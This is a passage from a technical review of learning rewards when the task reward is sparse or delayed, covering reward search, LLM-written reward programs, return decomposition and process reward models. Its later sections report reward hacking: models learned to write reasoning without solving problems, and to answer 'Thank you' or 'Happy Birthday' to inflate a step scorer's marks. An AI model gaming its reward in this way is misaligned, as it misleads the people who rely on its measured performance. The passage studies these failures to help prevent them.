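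times as long as the gradient itself. For a reward with ten weights, 11 pairs bring the error down to the size of the gradient. For a reward network with 10,000 weights, 100 pairs leave an error ten times the size of the gradient, and those 100 pairs take 200 training runs. (Salimans and colleagues add that the number of weights can overstate the difficulty, because many of them may be redundant.)

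"Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" perturbed the policy directly, so each score took one episode instead of a whole training run. The method still needed three to ten times as much data as A3C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, to match its final results on most Atari games. Running in parallel makes up for some of this, since each process only has to report one number per episode. With 1,440 processes, the method taught a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes.

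*Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (2021) introduced persistent evolution strategies, a compromise that joins short segments of training. With segments of five updates, a system could change the reward ten times during the fifty-update run instead of once at the end. But the proof that the estimate is unbiased assumes the same underlying parameters in every segment, so changing the reward partway through a run brings back some bias. The estimate also gets noisier as a run goes on, because each new segment adds another random change to the running total.

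### What if every candidate scores zero?

If no agent earns any primary reward, every $F_i$ is 0 and $\eta$ does not change. Salimans and colleagues note that some of the perturbed versions must do better than others for the search to learn. On some Atari games, their perturbed policies repeated a single action, so they had to change the network to make the policies vary enough to collect an occasional reward.

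Evolution strategies and meta-gradients both need successes to make progress. A meta-gradient needs the current policy to succeed occasionally, while a search needs one candidate reward function whose agent succeeds after a full training run, by which point the agent's policy may be very different from the one it started with.

This is an advantage only if good rewards are easier to find than good behaviour. In the ten-choice task, suppose each candidate reward favours one option at random in every choice, and the agent learns to follow it perfectly. Only one candidate in 1,024 leads to success. An agent choosing at random also succeeds once in 1,024 tries, but each try takes one episode rather than a training run. Searching by small changes to a candidate is no better, because rewards similar to a useless one are usually useless too.

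The comparison is different for a robot hand that has to pick up a cup. Success takes hundreds of well-coordinated movements, which random actions almost never produce. But a reward for bringing the fingers closer to the cup takes one line of code, and a programmer would think of it almost at once. The methods below avoid the zero scores either by using a denser score or by drawing candidates from a source with some prior knowledge of the task.

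### Training the reward function as an agent

In *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024) treat the reward function as a second reinforcement learning agent. Its action at each time step is the reward it gives the policy, and it learns from the task reward the policy later receives. PPO trains both agents. The method treats the policy's updates as part of the reward agent's unpredictable environment, so it never differentiates through them.

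The reward network is recurrent and takes the policy's whole history as input. During training it adds random variation to every reward it outputs, and PPO makes an output more likely if good results followed. When evaluating an output, the outer loop ignores any task reward received before the policy update that used that output, since the output can't have influenced it.

Without a meta-gradient, each update needs only first derivatives, and the policy can use any learning algorithm. However, the updates are noisier, because a black-box method has to estimate how rewards affect the policy by trying different reward values. A meta-gradient already includes this information. In the two-button example, its second factor encodes that a higher $\eta_A$ pushes the policy towards A. Pappalardo and colleagues discuss this trade-off but didn't measure it.

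The experiments used MetaWorld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. Each agent trained for 4,000 steps, which is eight episodes and only two rounds of policy updates. In three families of tasks (reaching a point, closing a door and pressing a button), agents trained on the learned reward succeeded more often than agents trained on MetaWorld's own hand-designed dense reward. Agents trained on the sparse success signal made little or no progress. The learned reward worked equally well for new positions of the goal, door or button. When the reward network was trained on ten kinds of task and tested on five new kinds, the success rate was considerably lower.

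The sparse signal was the only task reward that the reward network received as input, both in training and at test. But during meta-training, the outer loop scored the network with the hand-designed dense reward, so the meta-learning objective was never sparse. Pappalardo and colleagues also chose task families in which agents could make some progress on the dense reward, and they list meta-training with sparse rewards alone as future work.

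The results do show that a system can transfer knowledge from tasks with a dense reward to similar tasks without one. That could be useful when a simulator can measure distances that a real robot can't. However, the search requires many training runs. Each outer update used 30, and training continued until at least 200 updates had passed without improvement, so each learned reward took at least 6,000 short runs.

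### Reward programs written by language models

Language models offer another source of candidates. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues released in 2023, established the basic method. It gives a language model a description of the task and the environment's code, and the model writes a batch of reward functions as short programs. Eureka trains an agent on each program and measures how well the agent performs the task. It then gives the best program and its results back to the model and prompts it for improved versions.

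Later systems mostly changed which past programs go into the prompt. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges them in a search tree. In one of its prompts, the model receives a program, the value of each reward component at intervals during training, and the agent's success rates and episode lengths, and is told to write a version with different settings. In another, the model is told to combine components from several good programs.

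These component values help when every agent fails. If they show that the hand kept getting closer to the cup but never closed around it, the model can add a term for grasping. Evolution strategies would have only the agents' scores, which would all be zero. However, the component values don't prove progress, because the model chose what to measure.

Luck still matters. If one program in 20 leads to any success, a first batch of 16 has a 44% chance of containing no successful programs, while a search of 80 has less than a 2% chance. If only one in 1,000 does, a search of 80 has a 92% chance of containing none.

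*Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) provides the best evidence that this kind of search can overcome a rare primary reward. It used ten tasks in which two simulated robot hands cooperate, for example to stack blocks or catch a thrown object. Success was all or nothing, and agents trained directly on the success signal succeeded 1.4% of the time on average. Eureka's best rewards raised this to 79.2%, and the paper's new method, ARBO, reached 91.8%. Every search had a budget of 128 programs and used the same language model.

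ARBO runs the language model as an agent that can read the records of every earlier program, including training curves and error messages, and keep notes on what to try next. A fixed schedule outside the agent's control determines when it refines the best program and when it starts afresh. Other systems discard much of this material. In one tree search that Li and colleagues logged, 79% of the programs never appeared in a later prompt. ARBO's average after 64 programs was higher than any other method's after 128.

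In these experiments, the search worked without a dense score but needed a language model that could write a dense reward. Two of the five models that Li and colleagues tried performed poorly, especially on the robot-hand tasks. The benchmark is also public and comes with its designers' own dense rewards, so the models may have seen useful examples in training. Even a capable model can fail, since another search method, R★, used the same language model as ARBO and ended with a success rate of 0.0% on one of the catching tasks, where ARBO reached 60.3%.

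*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) also guides its search by success alone. Its system, LIMEN, writes both a reward program and a program that determines what the agent observes. On a task where a robot arm had to follow a moving target, searching over rewards alone reached 70% success. On the hardest of three grid worlds, which required several steps in the right order across several rooms, it reached only 1%, while searching over rewards and observations together reached 85%. The standard observations in that grid world were hard to learn from, and a better reward couldn't make up for that.

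The feedback also mattered. When the language model wrote 30 pairs of programs for the hardest grid world without seeing any results, they averaged 0.8%, and even the best was far worse than what the full search found. But the full search was unreliable. Of five attempts on that task, two reached about 70% or more and three stalled below 10%.

### Training the model that proposes rewards

In all these systems the language model itself stays the same, and it can use earlier results only if they are in its prompt. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, train the proposing model as well. A small language model with 0.5 billion parameters writes eight reward formulas. Each formula trains a separate policy, and the policy's success rate on held-out training tasks becomes the reward for the model that wrote it. A policy-gradient update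 then makes the better formulas more likely:

$$\nabla_\psi J=\mathbb{E}\big[\,v(\phi)\,\nabla_\psi\log\pi_\psi(\phi)\,\big].$$

Here $\phi$ is a formula, $\pi_\psi$ is the proposing model with parameters $\psi$, and $v(\phi)$ is the success rate. Cheng and colleagues call this an "empirical meta-gradient". It serves the same purpose as a meta-gradient, but the system differentiates only the probability that $\pi_\psi$ writes the formula, not the training that followed.

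The formulas combine a few ready-made measurements. For agents in simulated households (the ALFWorld benchmark), these were success and a score for the quality of the agent's steps in each third of an episode. People had designed the step scores for an earlier system, so the search only had to find a way to combine the measurements.

On kinds of household tasks that the policy hadn't trained on, training on success alone gave a success rate of 29.7%, and training on a plain average of the four measurements gave 30.5%. With the formula that the search found, the rate was 65.0%. A second version of the method divides training into ten rounds and picks a new formula for each, starting every round of the search from the previous round's best policy. It reached 76.4%, although its search used 800 epochs of policy training instead of 5,120.

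Cheng and colleagues also compared three ways of proposing formulas on school mathematics problems, training 56 policies for each. The final policy scored 79.2% with the trained proposer, 77.2% when GPT-4o wrote the formulas from a prompt that listed the previous scores, and 76.5% with random formulas. Training on correct answers alone gave 75.8%. So learning from the trials helped, but the 56 extra training runs added only 3.4 percentage points over training on correct answers alone, on a task where that primary reward already worked well.

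In one household run, the average score of the eight formulas rose from 0.44 to 0.87 within four rounds, mostly because the model stopped writing formulas that failed. Some of the early formulas had unbalanced brackets, and others penalised success. Good formulas were harder to tell apart because even identical ones scored differently. The model wrote one formula three times in the same round, and the three resulting policies scored 0.875, 0.893 and 0.879.

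### Cheaper scores bring back the short horizon

Stopping training on bad rewards early saves computation. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of which reward to train on as a bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payoffs. GPT-4 writes 4, 8 or 16 reward functions, and each gets its own policy. The system repeatedly picks a policy, trains it for about 1% of a normal run, and measures its task reward to guide the next pick. Promising rewards soon get most of the training time.

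Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO with total training budgets equal to 5, 10 or 15 normal runs. With the largest budget, ORSO achieved a 56% higher task reward on average than a Eureka-style search that trained every candidate reward function for equally long. It also matched or beat rewards written by human experts. With one graphics processor, ORSO reached the performance of the expert-written rewards about as fast as the Eureka-style search did with up to eight.

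But a score taken partway through training reflects only what has happened so far. In the fifty-update example, the better reward looks worse until the last update, so a system that compares rewards early will probably drop it. ORSO's theoretical guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it requires one candidate to have the highest cumulative reward at every point in training. LIMEN could also drop a good reward too early on the grid worlds, where it rejects any candidate whose agent hasn't reached a success rate of 1–5% after a short trial run.

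Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) shorten the runs in a different way in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted simulated robots to cope with changes in mass, friction or gravity. Their system adds a weighted sum of the robot's state and action variables to the task reward and tunes the weights with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also adapts the size and shape of its random changes. It tries 60 sets of weights in each of 100 rounds. Every policy starts from the previous round's best policy and trains for only 81,920 steps, so a reward scores well if it helps within those steps.

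The score is the robot's total task reward in 25 altered versions of its environment. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the average return in new environments was 1,674, compared with 622 under ordinary training, and the other three robots improved too. Usaratniwart and colleagues note that they tested only dense rewards. They also can't tell how much of the gain came from the learned reward, because picking the best of 60 policies 100 times in a row would probably help even if the reward never changed.

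### What 80 training runs buy

A search that tries 16 candidates in each of five rounds takes 80 training runs. With 16 machines, it takes only as long as five runs, because the candidates in a round can train in parallel but each round must wait for the previous one. On the robot-hand tasks in Li and colleagues' experiments, training and testing one candidate took about an hour on average, so a full search of 128 candidates took about 128 hours of training per task.

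| Method | Score that guides the search | Training runs | Denser than task success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pappalardo and colleagues | Hand-designed dense reward | At least 6,000 short runs | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Task reward during training | Equivalent of 5, 10 or 15 | Yes for walking robots, no for robot hands |
| Cheng and colleagues | Success rate on held-out training tasks | 40–128 | No |
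| Usaratniwart and colleagues | Total task reward in altered environments | 6,000 short runs | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Success rate for robot hands; cost, tracking error or delay elsewhere | 128 (72 for walking robots) | No for robot hands, yes elsewhere |
| Jaswal and colleagues | Success rate | Up to 90 (30 candidates, three runs each) | No |

LIRPG, by contrast, adjusts its reward while a single policy trains, so it needs only one run. The gap is smaller than 80 to 1, though, because Zheng and colleagues tried up to 24 combinations of settings on each Atari game. The later version, which evaluated rewards over whole lifetimes, used at least 2,000 lifetimes on Key-Box, far more than most of the searches in the table used.

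The comparison changes again if measurements of the primary reward are scarcer than the agent's experience. Suppose a training run lasts 10,000 episodes, and the search tests each finished agent on 100 more. The 80 runs take 800,000 episodes of training, but if the candidate rewards don't include the primary reward, the search measures it only in the 8,000 test episodes. LIRPG would train for 10,000 episodes and measure the primary reward in every one. The search therefore uses 80 times as much training experience but 20% fewer measurements, which could be a good trade when episodes are easy to simulate but the primary reward is hard to measure.

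Those 8,000 measurements give only 80 scores, which is too few to train a network with thousands of weights, so the smaller searches in the table work with short programs or formulas. The scores are also imprecise. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing all 100 test episodes and looking no better than one that never succeeds. If 16 agents each have a true success rate of 50%, the best of them will score about 59% on average by luck alone.

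Retraining with the winning reward and new random seeds shows how much of its score was luck. When Jaswal and colleagues did this with ten seeds and the same amount of training, the success rate of their best programs fell from 67% to 45% for a robot arm and from 55% to 48% for a four-legged robot.

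## Can a late outcome be divided into earlier signals?

Searching over reward functions takes at least part of a training run for each candidate. Return decomposition instead learns a reward from the ordinary episodes of a single run. It trains a model to predict the final outcome from the episode so far, then gives the agent a reward at each step equal to the change in the prediction. An action that makes success more likely is rewarded immediately, even if the primary reward arrives much later.

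### Paying for changes in a prediction

Suppose an agent has to pick up a key and open a door, and the primary reward is 1 if the door is open when the episode ends. The predictions might go like this:

| Event | Predicted chance of success | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Episode starts | 0.1 | – |
| Agent crosses the room | 0.1 | 0 |
| Agent picks up the key | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Agent walks to the door | 0.7 | 0 |
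| Agent opens the door | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The payments add up to 0.9, which is the outcome of 1 less the starting prediction of 0.1. This works for any episode, because the predictions in the middle cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(g_t-g_{t-1})=g_T-g_0 ,$$

where $g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$ and $g_T$ equals the outcome if the last prediction is right. The starting prediction doesn't depend on the agent's actions, so subtracting it doesn't favour one policy over another.

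If the agent drops the key down a well on its way to the door, the prediction falls from 0.7 to 0. The agent then receives a signal of 0.6 for picking up the key and −0.7 for dropping it. It gets credit for the useful action even though the episode earned no primary reward.

Return decomposition can also remove much of the noise that delay causes. In the earlier example of 1,000 two-way choices, where only the first affects the reward, an accurate prediction of the reward starts at 0.5, moves to 1 or 0 after that choice and stays there. The agent gets +0.5 or −0.5 for that choice and nothing afterwards, so every episode gives the correct gradient of 0.25.

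### What the model needs in order to learn

The model learns by ordinary regression on finished episodes. If $G$ is an episode's outcome and $h_t$ is its history up to step $t$, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\big(G-g_\phi(h_t)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters. The derivative with respect to $\phi$ doesn't pass through any policy update, so the method needs no truncation window and no stored checkpoints.

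Regression can work with few episodes. In the 1,000-choice example, a model that looks for one decisive choice could find it from about 20 episodes, because the chance that any irrelevant choice matches all 20 outcomes is only about 0.2%. But a model that gives every choice its own weight must fit 1,000 unknowns to only 20 outcomes, so it could divide the credit wrongly in infinitely many ways. So how well return decomposition works depends heavily on the kind of pattern the model tends to find.

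The model must also be trained on both successes and failures. If every episode ends the same way, its prediction never changes and it gives no intermediate reward. In the ten-choice task, the true chance of success under a random policy doubles with each right choice, from 1 in 1,024 at the start to 1 after the tenth. The intermediate reward for a right choice rises from about 0.001 at the first step to 0.5 at the last. The early rewards are tiny, but with an accurate model they always have the right sign. Learning the predictions takes about as many episodes as training a value function, since both require estimating the same chances from the same rare successes.

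Return decomposition uses a return predictor to give a step more reward if the step predicts success, whether or not the extra reward improves the trained policy. A meta-gradient instead increases a step's reward if the increase would have made the trained policy more successful.

### RUDDER

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced return decomposition in this form. For tasks with finite-length episodes and no discounting, it showed that each policy keeps the same expected return, and so the best policies stay the same, if the new rewards add up to the original return in every episode.

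A real predictor makes errors, so the rewards based on its predictions won't add up exactly to the actual outcome. RUDDER therefore adds a correction at the end of the episode, equal to the actual outcome minus the rewards already given. Those rewards include the first prediction, so that nothing is missing from the total. If the predictor always outputs zero, the correction is just the original late reward. RUDDER has an advantage over potential-based shaping, which leaves the late reward in place.

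The correction protects the best policy, but learning is fast only if the payments are accurate. Ideally the average payment at step $t$ is

$$q^\pi(s_t,a_t)-q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}),$$

where $q^\pi(s,a)$ is the outcome to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. An accurate forecast doesn't drift up or down on average, so the expected sum of all later payments is zero after any action. The agent can then judge an action by its immediate payment alone. But the ideal payments depend on the current policy, and RUDDER has to keep updating its predictor as the policy improves.

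The predictor is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose it because its prediction tends to change only when it stores something new. An ordinary feedforward network predicts from scratch at every step, and its random errors become spurious rewards. The late states of an episode can also reveal the outcome. If the agent's inventory shows a treasure at the end, a network could predict the outcome from that alone, without using the action that won the treasure. RUDDER reduces this problem by giving the network the changes between consecutive states. It also saves episodes whose outcomes the network predicted badly and trains on them more often.

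The clearest results come from three small tasks. In one, the agent makes 20 moves on a grid. Moving up and then right immediately costs 50 points but earns 150 at the end, while any other opening immediately earns 50. The remaining 18 moves are random and don't affect the score. RUDDER learned this task faster than standard value-learning algorithms and several kinds of potential-based shaping, and its lead seemed to grow exponentially with the delay. Each comparison used 100 trials. The reward was late but not rare, though, since an agent moving at random would find the right opening about once in 16 episodes.

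Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO and tested it on 52 Atari games. It learned faster than PPO alone on 32 games and finished with a higher score on 29. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 23 would happen by chance about half the time. RUDDER raised scores considerably on four games with long delays (Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest), where it should help, but each of those results is an average over only three training runs. Arjona-Medina and colleagues say that RUDDER may not help when rewards come promptly, because training the LSTM takes extra time. They also say that the LSTM has trouble with very long episodes. On Atari, the LSTM worked on chunks of 500 frames.

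### Later ways to divide the return

A simpler approach gives each state and action a fixed payment and fits the payments so that they add up to the return:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(G-\sum_{t}\hat r_\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big].$$

In *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out that there are usually too many ways to divide an outcome among earlier steps, because each episode provides only one outcome for many steps. Some of these divisions fit the returns perfectly but don't help train the policy.

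IRCR, a method from 2020, avoids the fitting problem by rewarding each state and action with the average return of the episodes that contained it. In the 1,000-choice example, the right first choice would get a reward of 1, the wrong one 0, and every other choice about 0.5. With 100 episodes, though, each 0.5 estimate is accurate only to about 0.07, so the agent also learns small, meaningless preferences in the other 999 choices. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes IRCR as an intuitive solution to the optimal reward problem, which meta-gradient reward learning also tries to solve.

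Ren and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their method picks $K$ of an episode's $T$ steps at random, adds up the learned rewards for those steps, and multiplies by $T/K$ to predict the return. This sampling saves computation and also penalizes learned rewards that vary a lot within an episode, because uneven rewards make the random sums unreliable. With $K=T$ the penalty disappears, and with $K=1$ the method spreads the return much as IRCR does. Ren and colleagues tested it on MuJoCo robots that received no reward until the end of the episode, a much longer delay than in LIRPG's tests. It did substantially better than earlier methods, and the penalty was crucial. However, as in LIRPG's tests, the rewards were delayed but not rare.

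*Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) uses a few successful demonstrations when successes are too rare to train an LSTM. It aligns the demonstrations with one another, using software that biologists use to compare proteins, and finds the events they share. It then rewards the agent as its own episode comes to match that pattern. In a small key-and-chest task with two to ten training episodes, Align-RUDDER gave above-average rewards to 96% of the key events, compared with 46% for the LSTM. It also mined a diamond in Minecraft, though not often. The method needs someone to supply demonstrations that follow a similar strategy.

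### Scoring the steps of a language model's reasoning

The same difficulty arises when language models solve mathematics problems, because checking the final answer gives one reward for a long chain of reasoning. A process reward model scores each step instead. People can label steps as right or wrong to create its training data, as in the PRM800K dataset. Math-Shepherd instead has a language model continue from each step several times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. That frequency estimates the chance of success, as a return predictor does.

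Both kinds of label take a lot of resources to collect. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, note that sampling eight continuations from each of ten steps adds 80 solutions per problem. By their count, collecting step labels this way took 38.8 times as much computation as training a model to judge only complete answers.

They also found a way to get step scores from final answers alone. Take two copies of a language model, $\pi_\phi$ and $\pi_{ref}$, keep $\pi_{ref}$ fixed, and define the score of a complete answer $y$ as

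$$r_\phi(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)} .$$

Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that right answers get high scores and wrong ones get low scores. A language model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word), so the logarithm splits into one term per token:

$$r_\phi(y)=\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{ref}(y_t\mid y_{<t})} .$$

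Each term is the payment for one token. With $\beta=0.05$, a token that $\pi_\phi$ considers twice as likely as $\pi_{ref}$ does earns about 0.035.

The running total of these rewards also predicts the final score. If $\pi_{ref}$ writes the rest of an answer, the average of $e^{r_\phi/\beta}$ over all possible endings equals the probability ratio for the part already written, because $\pi_\phi$'s probabilities for the endings add up to 1. So the total so far is a kind of average of the possible final scores, between their ordinary mean and their maximum. But it predicts the model's own score, which is only as good as the model's ability to evaluate complete answers.

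Yuan and colleagues trained such scorers on eight solutions to each of about 33,000 problems. The scorers picked the best of several answers more accurately than a scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels, and adding those labels to their training didn't improve accuracy further. But choosing among finished answers is easier than training a policy, because the policy that wrote the answers doesn't adapt to the scorer's mistakes.

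Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used these scores for training in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. Their system, PRIME, has the policy write several answers to each problem and checks the final results. It updates the scorer on those results, computes a reward for every token, and trains the policy on both these rewards and the final results. The scorer and policy start as copies of the same model, so all token rewards are zero at first.

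PRIME needed 40% of the steps to reach the same training reward as learning from final answers alone. Each step took about 28% longer (680 seconds instead of 531), but PRIME was still about twice as fast overall. Its final training reward was 6.9% higher. When Cui and colleagues used the scorer's predictions as a value function instead of as rewards, the gain was smaller. PRIME saves training steps but still needs primary reward, since the system checks every answer the policy writes.

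### Rewards inferred from expert reasoning

When answers can't be checked automatically, there may still be examples of good reasoning to learn from. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) trains a classifier to separate good reasoning from bad. The good examples are expert solutions and the policy's own solutions that end in the expert's answer. The bad examples are the policy's solutions that end in a different answer and expert solutions with inserted errors. If the classifier gives a token a probability $D$ of belonging to good reasoning, the token's reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$.

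Fanconi and colleagues compared rewards on every token, on every fifteenth token, and on the last token only. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a Qwen model trained to imitate the experts scored 70.1%. The score rose to 85.8% with a reward on only the last token and to 78.8% with rewards on every fifteenth token, but fell to 38.4% with rewards on every token. Rewarding only the last token worked best of the three in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

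This result mostly shows that the token scores were noisy, so it is weaker evidence against dense rewards than it looks. The system averaged the scores over each answer and gave every token the same credit, so the policy could not have learned which steps were good. The scores did contain some of that information, since in the best case they located the faulty step with 86.1% accuracy. The method also relies on a kind of primary reward, because comparing an answer with the expert's is very close to checking whether it is right.

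### Credit in long agent tasks

Language-model agents now do tasks that take many turns, such as searching the web or shopping online, and often get a single reward at the end. Several papers from 2026 propose ways to divide that reward among the turns. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has the language model judge its earlier actions again once the outcome is known.

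This takes an extra pass over each episode, which *GraphHCA* (2026) avoids with Bayes' rule. An action deserves credit if it is more common in successful episodes than in general, and the ratio of those two frequencies equals

$$\frac{P(\text{success from the next state})}{P(\text{success from the current state})} .$$

The ratio is $0.7/0.1=7$ for picking up the key and about 1.4 for opening the door. In the ten-choice task, the ratio is 2 for every right choice, whereas the rewards based on differences ranged from 0.001 to 0.5. Ratios therefore give early steps a fairer share of the credit. But the system still has to estimate the chances of success from episodes that succeeded, and dividing by a tiny, badly estimated chance can make the ratio very inaccurate.

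Credit for individual steps is usually noisier than credit for a whole episode. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two, weighting them at each decision according to the probability the model assigned to its response. This method had the highest average success rates among those compared on ALFWorld, the household benchmark, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, and needed no extra episodes. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that scores for single tokens, like PRIME's, are often noisy and generalise poorly. It gives credit to whole turns instead. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) learns step scores from pairs of episodes on the same task, training them so that the better episode's scores have the higher total. Unlike PRIME, it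 doesn't need an outcome that is simply right or wrong.

In *Self-Credit* (2026), the agent periodically summarises its work to save space and cites the turns that mattered most. The system compares the cited actions in successful and failed attempts at the same task, then gives extra credit to the turns the comparison supports. This method did better than the strongest competing methods on difficult search and research tasks. If all attempts at a task fail, the system has no success to compare with the failures. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about much earlier work, which mainly improves how an external reward is spread over an episode.

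### Paying for steps that only accompany success

A predictor can be accurate on past episodes and still reward the wrong things. Suppose half of a language model's problems are easy and half are hard, and it solves 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. It writes "let me check this" in 90% of its answers to easy problems and 10% of its answers to hard ones, but the phrase has no effect on whether the answer is right. If the predictor can't distinguish easy problems from hard ones, it starts at 0.5. Answers with the phrase are right 74% of the time, so the prediction rises to 0.74 when the phrase appears, and the policy receives a reward of 0.24 for writing it.

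The policy soon writes the phrase in every answer and still solves half the problems. A predictor that could distinguish easy problems from hard ones would have started at 0.8 for the easy ones and 0.2 for the hard ones, and given no reward for the phrase. The error comes from information the predictor misses, and it always misses some in long, complicated episodes.

RUDDER's final correction would cancel the 0.24 on average, so an agent that learns from its total reward would gain nothing by writing the phrase. An agent that judges each action by its immediate reward, as some versions of RUDDER do, would still be misled. PRIME and the method of Fanconi and colleagues don't have this correction.

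Another weakness of many process reward models is that they reward each step with its score instead of the change in score. In the key-and-door episode, the four predictions after the start add up to 2.5. If the agent waits in front of the door for ten steps while the prediction stays at 0.7, the total rises to 9.5. Rewarding the change in score would give a total of 0.9 in both cases.

### A policy that stopped solving problems

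Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, measured this kind of exploitation. They trained a step scorer on PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When the return was the sum of the step scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average over five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. The scorer gave high scores to steps in which the model thought about the problem and low scores to mistakes in the solution, and the model learned to think without solving the problems.

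The proposed remedy, PURE, evaluates an answer by its worst step. If the scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, the return for each of the first three steps is 0.2 and the return for the last is 0. Extra high-scoring steps therefore no longer raise the return. With this change, training stayed stable for more than 200 training steps and matched the accuracy of training on checked answers with about 30% as many training steps.

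But at step 270 the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the scorer's marks kept rising. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scorer gave these replies high marks because it processes text from left to right, so its marks couldn't reflect that no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues saw this kind of exploitation in every run that relied on the scorer alone.

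Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable. The benchmark average was 53.3% with this mixture, 49.3% with the scorer alone and 48.3% with checked answers for every problem. Most of the mixture's advantage comes from AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the others 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, the averages were 46.0%, 45.4% and 45.3%, in the same order. The mixture also did best on two other base models, by two to three percentage points. The paper reports each method's best checkpoint saved during training, so these results don't show the later collapse of the scorer-only runs. The best checkpoint would also be hard to pick without checked answers.

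The problem persisted in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), which used PURE's code and had to take some of its results from the last checkpoint before exploitation began. One run failed before its first checkpoint, even though it also trained on checked answers.

### Why step scorers are too generous

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, trace part of the problem to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are, because a single mistake makes the whole solution incorrect. A scorer that approves every step is therefore right 73.1% of the time. One widely used scorer recognised 95% of correct steps but only 31% of incorrect ones.

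Approving wrong work does more damage than rejecting good work. Suppose a system writes many answers and picks one that the scorer approves. If a share $p$ of the answers is right and the scorer approves every right answer and a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones, then even with unlimited attempts the pick is right with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\alpha} .$$

With $p=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.69$, this is about 27%, hardly better than picking at random. If the scorer instead rejected many right answers but accepted no wrong ones, the system would just need more attempts.

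Training amplifies these errors. A common training objective balances reward against distance from the starting model, weighted by $\beta$. Its solution multiplies the starting model's probability of each step by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the step's reward, and then rescales. With $\beta=0.1$, an undeserved reward of 0.3 multiplies a step's probability relative to its alternatives by about 20.

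Agrawal and colleagues train their scorer on pairs of steps that could follow the same partial solution, so that it learns to rank the right one higher. They create extra wrong examples by taking a later step from the same solution and presenting it too early, which increased the number of pairs from about 26,000 to 220,000 without new human labels. The share of wrong steps that the scorer approved fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, which is still high. The extra examples could teach the scorer to penalise valid shortcuts.

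### Retraining the scorer as the policy changes

New episodes can reveal a misplaced reward. Once the policy writes "let me check this" in every answer, only half of the answers with the phrase are right. A predictor trained on these answers keeps the estimated chance of a right answer at 0.5 when the phrase appears, so the phrase no longer earns a reward.

Cui and colleagues tested this by comparing a fixed scorer with scorers that PRIME kept updating. The fixed scorer, which had extra training on 500,000 examples, was highly accurate at first but became less accurate as the policy changed. The updated scorers became more accurate. An updated scorer that started without the extra training led to a better policy than one that started with it, perhaps because the scorer without it began as a copy of the policy.

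Retraining needs a steady supply of checked outcomes, and a policy can deteriorate badly between updates. In one run by Cheng and colleagues with doubled step scores, the model collapsed completely within five updates of first producing long, repetitive answers that passed the answer check. Another safeguard is to discard suspicious episodes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called PROF that trains only on answers whose step scores agree with the final result, so it also requires final results.

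### Could a meta-gradient correct the payments?

A meta-gradient could adjust the predictor's payments according to whether they improve the policy. Let $w$ be the payment for writing the phrase, and let $p$ be the probability that the policy writes it. If one policy parameter controls $p$, as in the two-button example, an average update moves that parameter by $\alpha w\,p(1-p)$, where $\alpha$ is again the step size. If the phrase changes the success rate by $\Delta$, the meta-gradient is approximately

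$$\underbrace{\Delta\,p(1-p)}_{\text{first factor}}\ \underbrace{\alpha\,p(1-p)}_{\text{second factor}} .$$

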